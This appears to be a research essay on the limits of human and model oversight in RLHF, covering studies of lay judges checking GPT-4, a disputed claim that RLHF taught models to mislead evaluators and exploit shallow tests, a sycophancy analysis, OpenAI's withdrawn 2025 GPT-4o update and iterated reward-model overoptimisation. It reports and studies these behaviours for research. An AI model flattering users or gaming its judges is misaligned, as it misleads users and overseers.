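GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so anyone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored the same. Participants finished with 74% correct, or 73% if they had received the research questions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

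The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions written for the wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

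This is direct evidence of error in human judges, measured against known answers, but nobody trained a model on their judgments, and the effect of doing so isn't obvious. A judge who trusts every answer equally adds the same offset to all of them, which cancels when the answers are compared. His scores favour neither right nor wrong answers, like those of the overseer who scored all the stock replies 1/2. Participants were somewhat more critical than that, because their confidence moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right. But that compares answers to different questions, and a learner's behaviour depends on how the judge would rank different answers to the same question.

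UK AISI asks in its agenda whether giving more weight to people's confident judgments could improve training. On these data it might help a little, since participants were more confident about correct answers. But it would also give extra weight to the wrong answers that participants' research had made more convincing.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, which found that people working with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. In the transcripts from a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. This suggests a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

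That strategy can work well without any checking. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and accepts the model's answer on the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, though the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions he can't answer himself. If the questions are harder and he knows none of the answers, they score 70%, the same as the model alone. The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, since harder questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and mistakes in a reading test, where participants could not finish the story in time and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

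In a smaller experiment with 192 people, participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 got 69% right, while GPT-3.5 alone got 75%. Those who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, not reliably different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues stress that these null results apply only to the simple methods they tried, and people in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues did improve. The judges were also lay people with little time, checking models that are now old. Experts would presumably make fewer mistakes, but designers most want oversight where even experts can't easily tell whether an answer is right.

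### Approval without correctness

Testing whether such errors affect a model's behaviour requires training the model on people's approval and then marking its answers with an answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two seven-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program.

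After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the question-answering settings, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. If this held up, it would come very close to demonstrating that the models learned their overseers' biases.

One paper's claim that RLHF teaches language models to mislead people may not hold up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. In the question-answering task, for instance, the passages were cut so short that most no longer contained the information needed to answer. A model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to sound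 persuasive. When they fixed the problems in one of the three settings and retrained, they found no evidence for the original claims.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the judge was a rule that rewarded any program passing the two easiest tests, rather than a person or a model of one. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and its verdicts agreed with the evaluators' almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. If the result stands, it shows that a model can learn to exploit shallow checks. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. That incentive follows from the arithmetic of regret, but this experiment no longer reliably shows how strong it is in practice.

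### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when that belief is false. Sharma and colleagues (2024) reported that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, other qualities being equal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a preference ends up in the trained model.

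Their analysis treats training as a reweighting of the answers that the untrained model would give. Each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(γ × reward) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1, where γ is the strength of training. This is Hedge's rule with rewards in place of losses. Let p be the probability that the untrained model agrees with a user's false belief. Let M₁ be the average of e^(γ × reward) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. Then

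probability of agreeing after training = pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

which is higher than p exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Suppose p is 30%, and every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 while every correction earns 0. With γ = 1 the trained model agrees 54% of the time, and with γ = 3 it agrees 90% of the time.

A model that is already confident of the facts changes less, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that confidence effectively removes the problem. This seems true only when training is mild. If p is 1%, the same rewards raise it to 2.7% with γ = 1 and to 17% with γ = 3.

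Weak training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. In the Bradley-Terry model of choices, this depends on the average log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can favour corrections even when labellers choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are clumsy, and labellers prefer the agreeing answer to them 60% of the time. The tenth is excellent, and labellers prefer that correction 99% of the time. Labellers then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher on average, and weak training makes the model less sycophantic.

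Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers, added a false hint from the user, such as a mistaken guess, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with a different model, the share of chosen answers that agreed with the user rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others.

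Selecting harder for a judge's approval makes the judge's mistakes more common, as in the earlier best-of-n calculation. But on most of the prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, and selecting harder made the answers more truthful. Even so, one model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

The experiment compares reward models with the truth, so its results combine the labellers' errors with the reward models' errors in fitting the labellers' preferences. Shapira and colleagues attribute the tilt to the labellers, because their theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and fits those preferences perfectly or nearly so. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, and the experiment had no fresh judgments from the original labellers to separate the two kinds of error. It is therefore unclear whether more labels would shrink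 the tilt.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with p = 30%, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for agreeing, so the trained model still agrees 30% of the time. Among policies no more sycophantic than the untrained model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training produces. The penalty works only on prompts where someone has established that the user's belief is false, so it needs information from outside the judge, as the trusted checks did. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

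They also conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Buttons that let users rate a chatbot's replies collect data this way.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

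The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

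The tests before release had mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have settled the matter. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so its judges had the same tastes as those who had supplied part of the training signal. If users overrate flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. Similarly, someone who monitors the help desk only through the overseer's scores sees padding as an improvement. The expert testers came closest to an independent check, but their doubts were vague and easy to set aside.

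Of all the cases here, this one looks most like overseer bias in a deployed system, but the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. OpenAI calls the account an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and published no measurements of how often the model's answers were wrong. Biased user ratings, inaccurate models of those ratings, and too much weight on them relative to OpenAI's other signals probably all contributed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

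### Asking the same judge again

If the problem is error in the learned reward model, new judgments should fix it. A reward model becomes inaccurate as training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so developers can pause training, ask the judge about the new answers, update the reward model and continue. Two recent papers tested how well this works.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced the human judge with a large reward model, called a gold model. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these choices, and then trained the language model against it.

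In the first round the language model eventually overoptimised, and its gold score dropped below zero. By the fourth round its gold score was above zero even after heavy training. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold model's narrowed each round, with little further improvement after the third. Keeping the choices from all earlier rounds worked best. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method tried.

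The gold model defines the truth here, so the judge has no bias and the only remaining error is the learned model's, which did not quite disappear. Another finding complicates the low-stakes argument, which relies on retraining a system that is already in use. The best results came from going back to the original language model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues instead kept training the latest version, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score of zero or below in the third and fourth. A blend of the old and new versions recovered gradually, and did better with a larger reward model. The models were tiny by current standards, so these results may not hold for the systems people use, but regret bounds can't rule out this problem because they assume that the learner can always change course.

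In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used larger models and had the judge explain its scores in words. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert judge. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. Neither task has an answer key. They wanted to get as much improvement as possible from few expert judgments, so a weaker model, the same as the one being trained, did most of the scoring.

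For comparison, training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the expert's average rating by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training on the weak judge alone overoptimised within a few hundred steps. Even when stopped at the best moment, it recovered only 8% of the possible gain for the stories and 39% for the plans.

Ye and Benton then tried two ways of updating the weak judge. The first was to put the expert's guidance into its prompt. They trained until the expert's ratings started to drop, collected fresh judgments, revised the prompt and resumed training. This recovered at most about 35% of the gain. Later rewrites of the scoring guidelines added little in either task, and for the plans the method did no better than the weak judge with its original prompt. The second was to train the weak judge on the expert's new judgments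 at regular intervals. For the stories, this recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and the full gain with three times fewer. For the plans, it recovered the full gain with ten times fewer.

The explanations mattered a great deal. When the judge had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as in the most successful story runs, training against it led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round. In some later rounds, training on the weak judge's scores lowered the expert's rating even though those scores still correlated with the expert's.

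These are good results for learned-model error, but they provide no evidence about the floor. A learner that recovers 100% of the gain does as well as a model trained directly on the expert, so it also learns whatever the expert gets wrong. If the help desk's overseer were the expert, this procedure would efficiently teach the learner to pad its answers.

The paper contains one hint that the expert's scores miss something. When Ye and Benton trained directly on those scores for too long, the outputs became repetitive, and they stopped the training by hand, based on the outputs rather than the scores. The expert graded each story separately, so its scores could not account for similarity between stories. Ye and Benton don't report whether the scores were still rising when they stopped, so the judged score and the true score may not have diverged.

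### Why nobody has measured the floor

To measure a bias floor, an experiment must train a model on a judge's feedback, keep collecting new feedback from the judge until learned-model error is small, and compare the result with a standard other than the judge. Each of these studies omits at least one of these steps.

| Study | Training on the judge | Fresh feedback from the same judge | Outside standard |
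|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | No | No | Verified answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, but disputed | No | Answer keys |
| Shapira and colleagues | Mostly best-of-n selection | No | Known answers |
| OpenAI | Yes | Not reported | Testers' impressions only |
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes | Four rounds | None |
| Ye and Benton | Yes | Several rounds | None |

Someone could combine them where the answers are known. Lay people could judge a model's answers to legal questions over many rounds, until the reward model predicted their verdicts well on the model's latest answers. A second copy of the model would train in the same way on the answer key. If the first ended up wrong on 12% of new questions and the second on 4%, the eight-point difference would be a fair estimate of the floor for those judges on those questions. The second copy is necessary because trained models also make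 mistakes of their own, as in the weak-to-strong tests.

Such an experiment would take a lot of human time, which may be why Wolf et al. and Ye and Benton used models as judges. It would also need to run long enough to distinguish a floor from slow learning, since a system can need millions of rounds to learn the better answer from a judge who only slightly favors it.

This experiment requires known answers. On a question such as whether a safety argument is sound, every available score is somebody's judgment. Researchers can bring in a better judge, but they then measure only the difference between the two judges. Suppose an expert correctly gives the plain policy a loss of 0.20, but shares a little of the overseer's taste for padding and gives the padded policy 0.24 instead of 0.30. By her ratings, training on the overseer adds 0.04 to the loss per round, when it really adds 0.10.

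UK AISI's agenda deals with this by assuming that every output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, even if nobody can see it at the time. This is reasonable for many outputs. Code eventually runs or fails, and a customer eventually learns whether the shop will take back an opened product. Checking judges against such outcomes, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for finished research projects, would measure bias only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and these may not be the questions judges most often get wrong.
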